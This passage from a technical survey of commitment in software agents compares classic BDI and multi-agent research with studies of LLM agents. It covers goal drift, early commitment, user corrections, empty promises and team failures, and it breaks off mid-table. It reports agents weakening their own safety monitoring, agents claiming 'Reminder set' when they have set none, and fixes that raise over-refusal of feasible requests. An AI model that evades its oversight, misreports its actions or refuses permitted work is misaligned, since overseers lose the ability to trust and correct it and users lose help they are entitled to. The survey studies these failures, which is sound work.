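A rough calculation shows why these results come out as they do. Suppose that reconsidering takes as long as c ordinary steps, that the goal lapses with probability p at each step, and that the agent checks every k steps. Checking costs c/k per step. A lapse falls on average halfway between two checks, so it wastes about k/2 steps, and lapses occur at a rate of p per step. The total loss per step is therefore about

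c/k + pk/2

which is smallest when k = √(2c/p). If a check takes one step and the goal has a 2% chance of lapsing at each step, k = √(2/0.02) = 10.

| Check every | Lost to checking, per step | Lost to a lapsed goal, per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 steps | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 20 steps | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The best interval falls to 5 steps if the world changes four times as fast, and rises to 20 if each check takes four times as long. The formula assumes that goals rarely lapse and that a step towards a lapsed goal only wastes time. If such a step does as much damage as losing 25 steps, perhaps because it deletes something, the agent should check every 2 steps.

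A designer seldom knows c and p in advance. Around 2000, Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge therefore let the agent decide when to reconsider as it ran. It estimated the value of thinking again and the value of acting, and reconsidered only when thinking seemed worth more. In their simulations, this agent outperformed agents with a fixed policy. But it needed a reasonable estimate of how its world was changing, which is hard to get in an unfamiliar setting.

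An LLM agent can do some reconsideration with very little extra computation, because the model already processes its context at every step and could in principle detect each time that the goal no longer applies. Whether it does so depends on how it was trained.

### Do LLM agents drift from their goals?

*Goal drift* is a gradual departure from the goal in an agent's instructions. Rauno Arike and colleagues studied its causes in their *Technical Report* (2025). Strongly worded instructions nearly eliminated drift in one of their setups, but were not enough to prevent it when the agent had first pursued a different, temporary goal.

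Distance may explain the drift, since by then a lot of text separates the model from its instructions. To test this, they replaced the temporary phase with one message that repeated a single token, and drift was low. When they restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated random sentences, drift was higher. They concluded that the model mostly continues the pattern it finds in its context. This is plausible, although random sentences are an odd substitute for an agent's own past decisions.

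More recent models resist direct pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports on a stock-trading simulation in which the agent has to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Recent models largely kept to that goal under pressure to abandon it, but when they were given the context of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too. This could easily happen in practice if a cheap model starts a job and a better one finishes it.

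In both studies the agent drops a goal that is neither achieved nor impossible, which Cohen and Levesque's definition rules out. But the cause is new. Other activity could not weaken a BDI agent's stored intention, whereas in an LLM agent's context the record of the agent's activity competes with the goal.

An agent that never drifted from its goal would be dangerous too. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that an agent holding firmly to its goal may lack *corrigibility*, the readiness to let people correct it or shut it down.

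### Do LLM agents commit too early?

The trade-off between bold and cautious agents reappears almost unchanged in LLM agents. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fetch a coin from a nine-room building without telling them which rooms were connected. "Aggressive" agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned only when a move failed. "Conservative" agents planned only as far as they had seen. The LLM wrote the plan itself in some versions and a formal description for a classical planner in others.

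Across 100 floor plans and three models, both approaches solved a similar share of the tasks. Without hints about the layout, the aggressive agents made far more failed attempts and saved few calls to the model. The researchers then added statistical hints, for example that one room lies west of another in 83% of the buildings. With these hints, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones, though they still made more failed attempts.

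The conservative agents never received the hints, so the 40% reflects the value of both the hints and boldness. The hints were also all accurate. The models tended to write likely connections into their formal descriptions as if they were certain, and would presumably have done the same with bad hints. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning where reliable background knowledge is available and mistakes do little harm, and conservative planning where mistakes do serious harm. They also tried a cruder version of Schut and Wooldridge's idea, in which agents began aggressively and turned conservative after a set number of failures. When the LLM wrote its own plans, this reduced failed attempts with little increase in calls.

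An agent can also commit too early to a conclusion. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) studied agents that search the web and write research reports. Once such an agent accepts a claim, the claim shapes its later searches and choice of evidence. With GPT-4o, later evidence invalidated 31.7% of the conclusions an ordinary research agent had accepted. When the researchers made the agent start from the least plausible of five rival beliefs, the figure was 46.4%.

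Their remedy is a program that keeps a graph of which claims rest on which evidence. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, an LLM estimates three quantities between 0 and 1: how far the conclusion would narrow the alternatives, how much contrary information it would suppress, and how much work it would take to reverse. The program averages them and multiplies by the estimated chance that later research will miss a mistake. In one mode, it accepts the conclusion only if the product is below 0.35. If the average is 0.5 and the chance of missing a mistake is 50%, the product is 0.25 and the conclusion passes. If that chance is 80%, the product is 0.4 and the agent has to keep looking.

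With this layer, the share of accepted conclusions that later failed fell from 31.7% to 13.1%, or from 46.4% to 20.2% after the implausible start. Some drop is almost inevitable when a program blocks doubtful cases. The reports also contained more of the findings they should have, which is better evidence that the layer helps. These gains were useful but small, from 16.2% to 19.6% of those findings with GPT-4o on one benchmark, and from 36.5% to 40.3% with the newer GPT-5.4.

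If new evidence undermines a conclusion the agent has accepted, the program withdraws that conclusion and everything that depended on it, but keeps independent findings. Abaskohi and colleagues trace this method to the 1970s, when Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman, and then Jon Doyle, built systems that recorded the reasons for each belief so that a program could retract everything that depended on a bad assumption. Abaskohi and colleagues add an attempt to predict, before the agent accepts a conclusion, how hard that conclusion will be to undo.

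### Do they persist too long?

A single-minded agent stops when it believes its goal is impossible, so it must be able to recognise when that is the case. In planning tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, LLMs recognised this in fewer than one in ten of the episodes where no plan could work. An agent with that weakness will behave much like a blindly committed one, even if it has instructions to give up on hopeless tasks.

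Persistence can also do harm when the goal is achievable. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described agents weakening their own safety monitoring during routine work, and that the company considered over-persistence a possible but unsatisfying explanation. Rao and Georgeff's strategies would not have prevented this, because they determine only whether an agent keeps a goal, not what it may do to reach it.

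### What happens when the user changes the request?

People often change their minds while an agent is working. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this on 165 website tasks, such as shopping or finding a route. The user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail, by default about 60% of the way through the task. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 38% and Mistral Large 3 about 23%.

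These figures don't show how much harm the interruption did, because the comparison runs received only the original, incomplete request, and no agent received the full request at the start. The agents would have failed some of the tasks anyway. The researchers also report that DeepSeek-V3.1 did slightly worse with three updates (20.6%) than with two (21.2%), and suggest that later messages interfered with earlier ones, but the difference is a single task.

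One of the paper's examples reveals more about the cause. An agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old address in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site recalculate the routes before answering. When Haiku failed both with and without the added requirement, the update also made it write about 2,600 more tokens on average, compared with 350 for Opus.

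The agent with the map needed to work out which of its earlier results depended on the old starting point. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) treats this as the central problem. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered the remainder by rating. If the user says "also check the reviews", all three results are still valid. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the location filter is out of date, and so is the rating filter, because it worked from the old list.

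Chowdhury proves that nobody can make these decisions reliably by looking at one step at a time. The rating requirement hasn't changed, so from the rating step alone, the airport request looks the same as a change that affects neither filter. Keeping the result is wrong for the airport request, but discarding it is wasteful in the other case, so any fixed rule that sees only that step must get one of them wrong.

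In 1,080 simulated changes to travel plans, an agent that ignored the change always answered the wrong question, and one that reused all its earlier work was right 67% of the time. Starting again was always right but used 119 units on average. A rule that followed the dependencies to decide whether to keep, repair or discard each result was also always right and used 68 units, a reduction of 43%. GPT-4o achieved 44% of that reduction when it judged the results one by one, and 90% when it only had to identify the type of change and an ordinary program worked out the consequences, even with the requests reworded to be less explicit.

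The three models that made these judgments are old, and newer ones may well do better at judging step by step. But the proof doesn't depend on the model. A program that doesn't record which results depend on which others will reuse outdated results or redo work that is still valid, whether or not it contains an LLM, so this is a clear case of an old failure recurring through the same mechanism.

In a further test with GPT-5, Chowdhury kept the work already done but varied what the agent could read about it. With the full message history, the agent passed 11% of 120 runs, no better than if it had started over. With a short statement of what it had done and what remained, it passed 52%. Pakhomov and colleagues had found that rewriting an agent's history can do harm, but their rewritten history presented a mistake as already corrected, whereas Chowdhury's summary matched the actual state of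 the environment.

The method works only if the program has recorded every dependency and the agent can safely discard what it no longer needs. Discarding the result of a hotel search does no harm, but if the agent has already paid for a room, dropping the goal doesn't cancel the booking.

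## What do an agent's messages and promises commit it to?

An agent that books a hotel and then drops the goal behind the booking still has an agreement with the hotel. It can drop an intention without telling anyone, but a promise gives someone else a reason to rely on the agent. Multi-agent researchers wanted programs from different designers to make agreements, so they had to decide what a message such as "I'll deliver the box" means. The best-known standard defined messages by what the sender believes and intends, which outsiders can't check. A rival proposal defined them by the obligations they create. That proposal helps explain why some LLM agents now promise reminders they can't send.

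### Separating a message's type from its content

Multi-agent systems researchers started from speech act theory, a philosophical theory that treats speaking as a kind of action. In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) give the example of a speaker who can inform someone that a door is open, request that it be open, or promise that it will be. The three messages have the same content but differ in type.

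If messages are actions, a planner can include them in a plan. In 1979 Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault defined speech acts in the STRIPS format. In their definition, as Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) present it, one precondition of a request is that the speaker believes the hearer can perform the requested action.

KQML, a language from a US defence research programme of the late 1980s, separates a message's type from its content. In *The KQML Language*, a query about IBM's share price has the type "ask-one" and the content "(PRICE IBM ?price)". The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, later published a library of 22 message types. In an example from FIPA (2002), agent i asks agent j to deliver a box.

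| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | request |
| Sender | agent i |
| Receiver | agent j |
| Content | j delivers box 17 to location (12, 19) |
| Language of the content | FIPA-SL |
| Label for replies | order 567 |

Agent j replies with a message of type "agree", which repeats the action and adds that the order has low priority. A program can detect from the message types alone that i has asked for something and j has accepted.

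### How FIPA defined the types

FIPA gave each type a precondition and an intended effect, much as STRIPS did for physical actions. If i informs j that φ, the definition is:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but leans one way. So if i tells j that it is raining, i must believe that it is raining and must not believe that j already has a view. The intended effect is that j comes to believe it too. A STRIPS action always has its listed effects, but j may not trust i, so i can't assume that j will believe the message.

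FIPA defines an "agree" message as an inform message whose content is that the sender intends to do what the other agent requested. It took its notion of intention largely from Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. When agent j agrees to agent i's request to deliver the box, j is reporting its own state of mind, and the definition gives i no claim on j if the box never arrives. Similarly, a "cancel" message only reports that the sender no longer wants the action done. To stop j, i has to send a separate request, which j is free to ignore.

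In places, the standard's English descriptions include more than its formulas do. For example, an agent sends a "request-when" message to ask another agent to act as soon as some condition becomes true. According to the description, a receiver that doesn't refuse takes on a commitment that lasts until the condition comes true, the sender cancels or the receiver backs out. But the formula beside it covers only the sender's intention.

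### Singh's objection

In 1998 Munindar Singh argued that definitions like these can't serve as a standard because nobody can tell whether an agent complies. An agent that reports rain complies only if it believes it is raining. Most programs have no data structure called "beliefs", and two programs with identical entries in such a structure may still behave differently. Even someone who reads the source code may be unable to tell what an agent believes. FIPA acknowledged in 2002 that it had not solved the problem of testing whether agents conform to its formal model.

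The definitions also rule out some ordinary business messages. A seller who ends a negotiation by saying "so the price is $5" to confirm the deal breaks the rule for informing, because the seller believes the buyer already knows the price. FIPA also assumed that senders are sincere, which is a strong assumption for agents that bargain with each other.

Singh's *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* proposes defining messages by public commitments instead. In an auction, raising your hand counts as a bid whether or not you meant to make one, and a message between agents can work the same way. On this account, a promise commits the sender to doing the action, intending to do it, and being able to do it. Outsiders can often check whether the sender did the action and was able to, but they usually can't check whether it intended to.

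| Message | Required state of mind under FIPA | What the sender answers for under Singh's proposal, apart from sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| "The box has arrived" | believes it, and doesn't believe the receiver already has a view | it is true, and the sender has reason to know |
| "Deliver the box" | believes the receiver is the one to do it, and doesn't believe it already intends to | the receiver will take on a commitment to deliver it |
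| "I'll deliver the box" | believes that it intends to deliver it | it will deliver the box, and is able to |

### From offer to delivery

A *social commitment* has four main parts, written C(debtor, creditor, condition, action). The debtor owes the creditor the action once the condition holds. Fuller versions add a deadline, a way to release the debtor, or the group whose rules apply. A BDI agent's commitment to its own goal, by contrast, needs no creditor.

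In *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) outline how commitments arise in a sale. Suppose a seller offers a printer for £100 and promises to deliver it within a week of the buyer accepting. The offer creates the commitment C(seller, buyer, the buyer accepts, the seller delivers within a week).

| Event | What the seller owes | What the buyer owes |
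|---|---|---|
| The seller makes the offer | the printer, if the buyer accepts | nothing |
| The buyer accepts | the printer, within a week | £100 |
| The seller delivers on time | nothing, having discharged the commitment | £100 |
| The buyer pays | nothing | nothing, having discharged the commitment |

If the week passes without a delivery, the seller has violated the commitment. The buyer could release the seller before then, or the marketplace's rules might let the seller cancel and owe compensation instead. Singh called such rules about commitments *metacommitments*.

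Anyone who sees the messages and the delivery can keep this record without knowing how either agent works. The record can still be incomplete. If no payment arrives, the seller can't tell whether the buyer never sent it or the network delayed it. Chopra and colleagues therefore let a programmer give the seller's agent a rule for such cases, such as sending a reminder every day until the payment arrives or the agent has sent five reminders.

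### Promises that an LLM agent can't keep

A chatbot that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way to do so, because its loop stops after the reply and doesn't start again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied three related failures:

- An *empty commitment* is a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out.
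- An *unanchored* promise is one the agent could keep but has done nothing to set up. It has a reminder tool and says "I'll remind you at 9", but doesn't call the tool.
- A *false action claim* is a statement such as "Reminder set" when the agent has set no reminder. It resembles the false reports of success that agents give after failed tasks.

An empty commitment is defective as soon as the agent makes it, because the agent's configuration shows that it lacks the ability it has implicitly claimed. With most promises, you have to wait to find out whether they will be broken. Singh's proposal made this claim of ability public, while FIPA's definition of "agree" left it to the sender's own beliefs.

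Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for something that would outlast the conversation, such as a reminder to pay the rent, an alert when a software test finishes, or a callback from a person. They tested these requests on four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in five setups. The table shows how often the models failed when the prompt contained no information about their runtime except a list of any tools.

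| Setup | Responses with one of the three failures |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

When the models had no tools, 37.2% of responses contained an empty commitment and 8.7% contained a false action claim. The failure rate ranged from about 35% for Qwen3.5 9B to 60% for Ministral 3 14B. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of responses, and its responses usually made clear that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

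The 45.9% is probably too high. An automatic checker labelled the responses, and when the researchers compared it with human annotators, only 69% of the failures it flagged were real. Their most cautious correction lowers the figure to 31.5%. They also wrote about half of the requests from templates, because requests for later action were very rare in the public chat logs they searched. The models failed on 51.7% of the template requests but only 26.2% of those adapted from voice assistant commands. GPT-6.1 Sol's score is also less reliable because the model judged its own replies.

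Tang and colleagues conclude that every model, even the strongest, still makes unanchored promises. Their evidence is thin for the setup with a scheduler. Gemma 4 12B made none there, apart from replies that mainly asked the user for details, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was 1.2%, with a margin of error that includes zero.

FIPA's logic ruled out these failures by assuming that an agent is always right about its own intentions and that intending to do something leads it to plan how. Under these assumptions, an agent that sincerely agreed to send a reminder would already be working out how to send it. An LLM agent can write "I'll remind you" without calling the reminder tool, because the sentence and the call are separate outputs. This cause is new, but the older idea of judging a promise against the sender's abilities is still a good way to detect the failure.

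### Three fixes and their cost

Because an agent could avoid false promises by refusing every request, Tang and colleagues also measured *over-refusal*, the share of requests the agent could have carried out but declined. They tested three fixes on the open-weight models. The first added facts to the prompt, for example that the agent runs only when the user sends a message. The second told the model to either call the right tool or say that it can't help. In the third, the checker examined each finished reply, and the model rewrote any that the checker flagged. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

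| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusal with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give a rule | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts has almost no downside and clearly helps an agent that has no tools. It doesn't help an agent that has a scheduler, where the remaining problem is often that the model doesn't use the scheduler. The rule prevents more false promises, but it also makes models decline to set reminders when they could.

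Rewriting looks best in the table, although it raised over-refusal by 5 points in the setup with memory. Its advantage may be smaller than it appears, because the same checker selected the replies to rewrite and scored the results. Rewriting also leaves the tool calls unchanged. Telling the user that there is no reminder is much better than making a false promise, but the user still doesn't get one. A natural next step would be to send the model back to make the missing call, which none of the three fixes does.

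### Should agents talk in ordinary language?

Most LLM agents exchange messages in ordinary language. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that this is inefficient and ambiguous, and that their field developed structured alternatives decades ago. In their presentation of the paper, they point out that "a car is coming" could be information, a warning or a request. In a commercial example from Chopra and colleagues, a "quote" can be either the last price at which a share traded or an offer to sell. Only the offer creates a commitment, so an agent that confuses the two may act as if it has a deal when it doesn't.

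The older languages addressed this only in part. None of FIPA's 22 message types is a warning, so the message about the car would presumably go out as an ordinary inform. Each FIPA message had a field that could name the vocabulary its content used, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) notes that FIPA provided no way to reconcile two agents' vocabularies if they differed. Chopra and Singh add that the standard meanings seldom fitted a particular application, so developers added their own and left them undocumented. As a result, two agents could misunderstand each other even when their messages were correctly formed.

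These languages were also rarely used outside research and specialised systems. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), FIPA systems never spread widely on the open Web, where simpler standards prevailed. In *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of 18 communication protocols, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) blame rigid, hand-built vocabularies that were hard to maintain. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to laboratory instruments, adds that the definitions based on beliefs and intentions proved impractical to implement and verify, much as Singh had argued.

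Bădică and colleagues compare natural language with formal messages. Agents that use natural language can ask what a message meant and express things no designer foresaw. Formal messages are easier to verify, and natural language may be too inefficient for thousands of agents that talk to each other constantly.

La Malfa and colleagues are right about the ambiguity, but returning to KQML or FIPA would also bring back definitions that nobody could check. There is a better case for letting agents discuss a deal in ordinary language and then record the resulting obligations in a fixed form. For example, an agent could ask whether a quote is an offer, and record the debtor, creditor, condition and action only after the other agent confirms that it is. *CBCL* (2026) takes up the public side of Singh's proposal. It presents a formal language that agents can extend, in which an agent that adopts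 a new set of terms publicly binds itself to their definitions.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

Two recent standards cover part of what KQML and FIPA attempted. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Developers often combine them, using A2A to pass a task to a suitable agent and MCP to give that agent its tools.

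MCP specifies how a program connects to a tool, lists what is available, formats a call and reports an error. Each tool comes with a description of the inputs it accepts, so software can reject a call with a missing date. A2A specifies the format of messages between agents and gives each task an identifier and a series of states. According to *LAP*, A2A's task handling descends from FIPA, which had already separated a message's type from its content and standardised a procedure for delegating work.

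Neither standard settles what a message means. Yuan and colleagues use the request "Book a flight to Springfield", which could refer to the city in Illinois or the one in Massachusetts. MCP can deliver that request in the correct format, but it has no mechanism for asking which city the user meant. It also doesn't ensure that the agent and a tool called "book_flight" define a booking the same way. One might treat it as a reservation that the customer can still cancel, and the other as a paid ticket.

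According to the survey, A2A goes further by explicitly supporting clarifying questions and shared context, but it only partially supports verifying results. Yuan and colleagues also write that A2A doesn't specify how agents should resolve an ambiguity, so it seems to let them ask questions without specifying when they should. Developers handle what a protocol leaves open in prompts and custom code, which may not work with other developers' agents.

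*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) points out that both standards also assume every participant will conform to an interface fixed in advance. The older languages assumed this too, and often that agents would be truthful and cooperative. An agent can follow the format and still make a promise it can't keep. A reminder tool's description lists the inputs it needs, but Tang and colleagues observe that developers almost never tell the model whether it will run again after its reply.

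## Why do teams of agents fail at shared tasks?

Agents that understand each other's messages perfectly can still fail as a team if one of them learns something the others need and doesn't pass it on. Researchers ran into this repeatedly in the early 1990s. Their remedy was a form of commitment that obliges each member to tell the others when the shared goal is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing. Teams of LLM agents show some of the same failures, but a large study of their logs also recorded many that could have happened to an agent working alone.

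### Helicopters that left each other behind

In 1995 and 1996, a group at the University of Southern California ran simulated companies of up to eight attack helicopters, each with a program as its pilot. The programmers had written coordination rules by hand for each situation. For example, a scout that had finished looking over a battle position had to inform the helicopters waiting behind it. This worked with two or three pilots, but as the companies grew and the missions became more complex, the teams kept breaking down. In 1997, Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, listed nine of these breakdowns, including the following:

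- The commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders before the others did and set off without them.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a long detour around a threat that no longer existed.
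- Every helicopter ran out of ammunition, and the company failed to conclude that its mission was over.

The group first responded by adding more rules. But the programmers had to see a failure before they could write a rule for it, and larger missions kept producing new failures.

Nick Jennings had similar trouble with GRATE, a system whose agents diagnosed faults in an electricity network in northern Spain. In *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (1992), he reports that agents kept working towards a goal after another agent had found it obsolete. When something more important came up, they dropped requests without telling whoever had made them. They also waited for the results of tasks that other agents had abandoned.

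### Why individual commitments don't make a team

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses a convoy of two cars to explain why teams fail at shared tasks. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this.

Suppose A realises that they don't know where B lives. A can't lead B home, so A sensibly drops the goal, and nothing in the agreement stops A from driving away. Or suppose B recognises a street and now knows the way. B has achieved their goal, so they may pull over to enjoy the view. The arrangement can fail even if neither of these things happens. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may assume that B knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop.

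An individual agent with a persistent goal keeps that goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. This definition can't be extended to a team of two just by replacing belief with *mutual belief*, which means that both members believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on. If one member privately discovers that the goal is impossible, it must drop the goal. The two then no longer share the goal, although the extended definition says that they share it until they mutually believe it is achieved or impossible.

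Levesque and his co-authors therefore required less of each member. An agent has a *weak goal* that p if one of these holds:

- It doesn't believe that p is true yet, and has the goal that p will become true.
- It believes that p is true, and has the goal of making this mutually believed.
- It believes that p can never be true, and has the goal of making that mutually believed.

The team's *joint persistent goal* is then, in a shortened notation:

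MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)]

MB stands for mutual belief, and q is the reason for having the goal. MG(p) means the members mutually believe that each of them wants p, and WMG(p) means they mutually believe that each has at least the weak goal. So the members start by wanting something they agree isn't true yet. They can rely on each other's weak goals until they all agree that the goal has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

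Levesque and colleagues prove that when a team has a joint goal, each member is individually committed to it. They also prove that a member who privately learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible becomes committed to letting the others know. In the convoy, B has to signal before leaving, and until B signals, A can assume that B is still following.

The theory assumes that team members can always reach mutual belief, but they can't if messages can get lost. The sender needs an acknowledgement, the receiver then needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on without end. Working systems therefore have to rely on something weaker than mutual belief.

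### How STEAM and GRATE* used joint intentions

Tambe's program STEAM gave every pilot the same 283 rules for teamwork, none of them specific to a mission. Developers marked certain activities, such as flying a route or engaging the enemy, as team activities. In the basic procedure, the leader announces a team activity and every member confirms before anyone starts, so that no pilot sets off alone. If the leader hears no reply within a time limit, it repeats the message.

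No member can end a team activity without telling the others. If a pilot agent spots tanks on the way home, it broadcasts that the flight plan is off. It also sends the tanks' position and direction, because a developer has recorded that the team will need them for its next activity, evading the tanks.

Developers also specify how the members' roles combine. Scouting a battle position requires both a scout and a company that waits for it, so the company can infer that the activity has failed if the scout crashes. The pilots then look for a replacement that can scout and whose current role isn't critical. If there is none, they all return to base. Engaging the enemy requires just one helicopter with ammunition, so that activity fails only when every member has run out.

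Announcing everything would flood the radio. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of staying silent, and a pilot sends the message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c

Here τ is the probability that the others don't already know the fact, C_mt is the penalty for the mix-up if they don't, and C_c is the penalty for sending the message. STEAM used only the values "low", "medium" and "high", but invented numbers, with C_c set to 1, show how the rule works.

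| Fact | τ | C_mt | Expected cost of silence | Send? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We have reached the next waypoint, in clear weather | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 | no |
| We have reached the next waypoint, in poor visibility | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | yes |
| There are tanks ahead | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | yes |

Tambe compared this "balanced" policy with a "cautious" team that always communicated and a "reckless" one that rarely did. Four helicopters flew an attack mission under six sets of conditions, such as poor visibility or a higher penalty for sending messages. The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission every time, but the cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six helicopters, the simulation of the cautious team could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way or stranded at the battle position.

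On another mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team did fine with only one or two messages. It failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late at the meeting point. A team that hardly communicates can therefore pass a test in which nothing unexpected happens.

STEAM addressed all nine of the original breakdowns, as expected, since Tambe designed it with them in mind. Its use in other settings is a better test. The transport mission reused every teamwork rule and needed no new ones, but a simulated football team could use only 38% of them. The players were poor at recognising when a teammate had failed, for example at completing a pass, and the rules for repairing a team depend on recognising such failures.

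Jennings's improved system, GRATE*, extended joint commitment from the goal to the plan. Its agents had to tell the others if the agreed plan would no longer work, or if someone had missed a step, even when the goal was still worth pursuing.

In *Using joint responsibility to coordinate collaborative problem solving in dynamic environments*, Jennings and Mamdani (1999) tested this on three agents diagnosing a network fault. They made the joint work pointless at some moment and measured how long each agent kept working on it, averaged over 100 runs. They compared GRATE* agents with agents that formed no explicit team and with "selfish" agents, which made a joint plan but quit it without telling the others. The GRATE* agents wasted significantly less effort than either group, and the selfish agents wasted the most.

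So a joint plan without a duty to inform was worse than no joint plan. However, the agents without a team still exchanged routine information, whereas the researchers had switched this off for the selfish agents. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sharing information helps than that joint commitment does. Jennings's *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* reports that coordination required negligible extra processing.

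### The contract net

A team also has to decide who does what. The best-known older method is the *contract net*, which Reid Smith published in 1980. It works like a call for tenders:

1. An agent with a task to hand out, the manager, announces the task, who may bid, what a bid should contain and the deadline.
2. Agents that are able and free to do the task send bids.
3. The manager picks a bid and awards the contract.
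4. The winner does the work, or splits it up and becomes a manager itself, and reports the result.

The method needs no permanent manager and gives work to agents that are available. But it hands out tasks one at a time, which can produce a poor overall allocation. Suppose agent A would need 2 hours for task 1 and 3 hours for task 2, agent B would need 3 hours for task 1 and 10 hours for task 2, and each can take only one task. If the manager announces task 1 first, A wins it with the faster bid. B is left with task 2, so the whole job takes 10 hours instead of the 3 it would have taken with the tasks swapped.

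The contract net also assumes that someone has already divided the job into fairly independent parts. Contractors report to the manager and have no obligations to each other, so if one discovers something that makes another's work pointless, the news has to go through the manager. The basic version also assumes that bids are honest, which is risky when the agents have different owners.

Many LLM teams are organized similarly, but without the bidding. A lead agent splits the job, gives each part to a helper and collects the results, so how well it splits the job matters just as much.

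### Fourteen ways in which LLM teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) is the most detailed catalogue of these failures. Its dataset contains 1,642 logs from seven open-source systems that worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks. One system, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. MetaGPT also imitates a company, but works like an assembly line with written procedures. In others, a supervisor directs specialist agents. The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, though the tasks differed too much to rank the systems fairly.

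To build the list of failures, six experts read about 150 logs from five of the systems without fixing the categories beforehand. The logs averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three experts then separately labelled five logs at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

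OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it reported matched the experts' labels. Its kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77. When human experts did a further check on two systems and two sets of tasks that hadn't shaped the list, kappa was 0.79.

The final list, called MAST, has 14 kinds of failure. The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of recorded failures, not of runs.

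| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
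| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The most common failure in the "misalignment between agents" group involves only one agent, whose actions don't match its reasoning. Failing to ask, withholding information and ignoring others together account for less than 10% of the total. This may be an undercount, because logs don't show messages that were never sent, and the consequences may look like some other failure. Cemri and colleagues warn that similar behaviour can have different causes. Still, most of the recorded failures could also happen to an agent working alone.

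The percentages also depend on the models tested. Two hundred of the logs came from CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023, and 196 of those contained repeated steps. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often today's agents fail in each way.

### Which failures did the older research diagnose?

Several of the MAST failures have close counterparts among the helicopters and the GRATE agents, but not all of these have the same cause.

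| LLM failure | Older case | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
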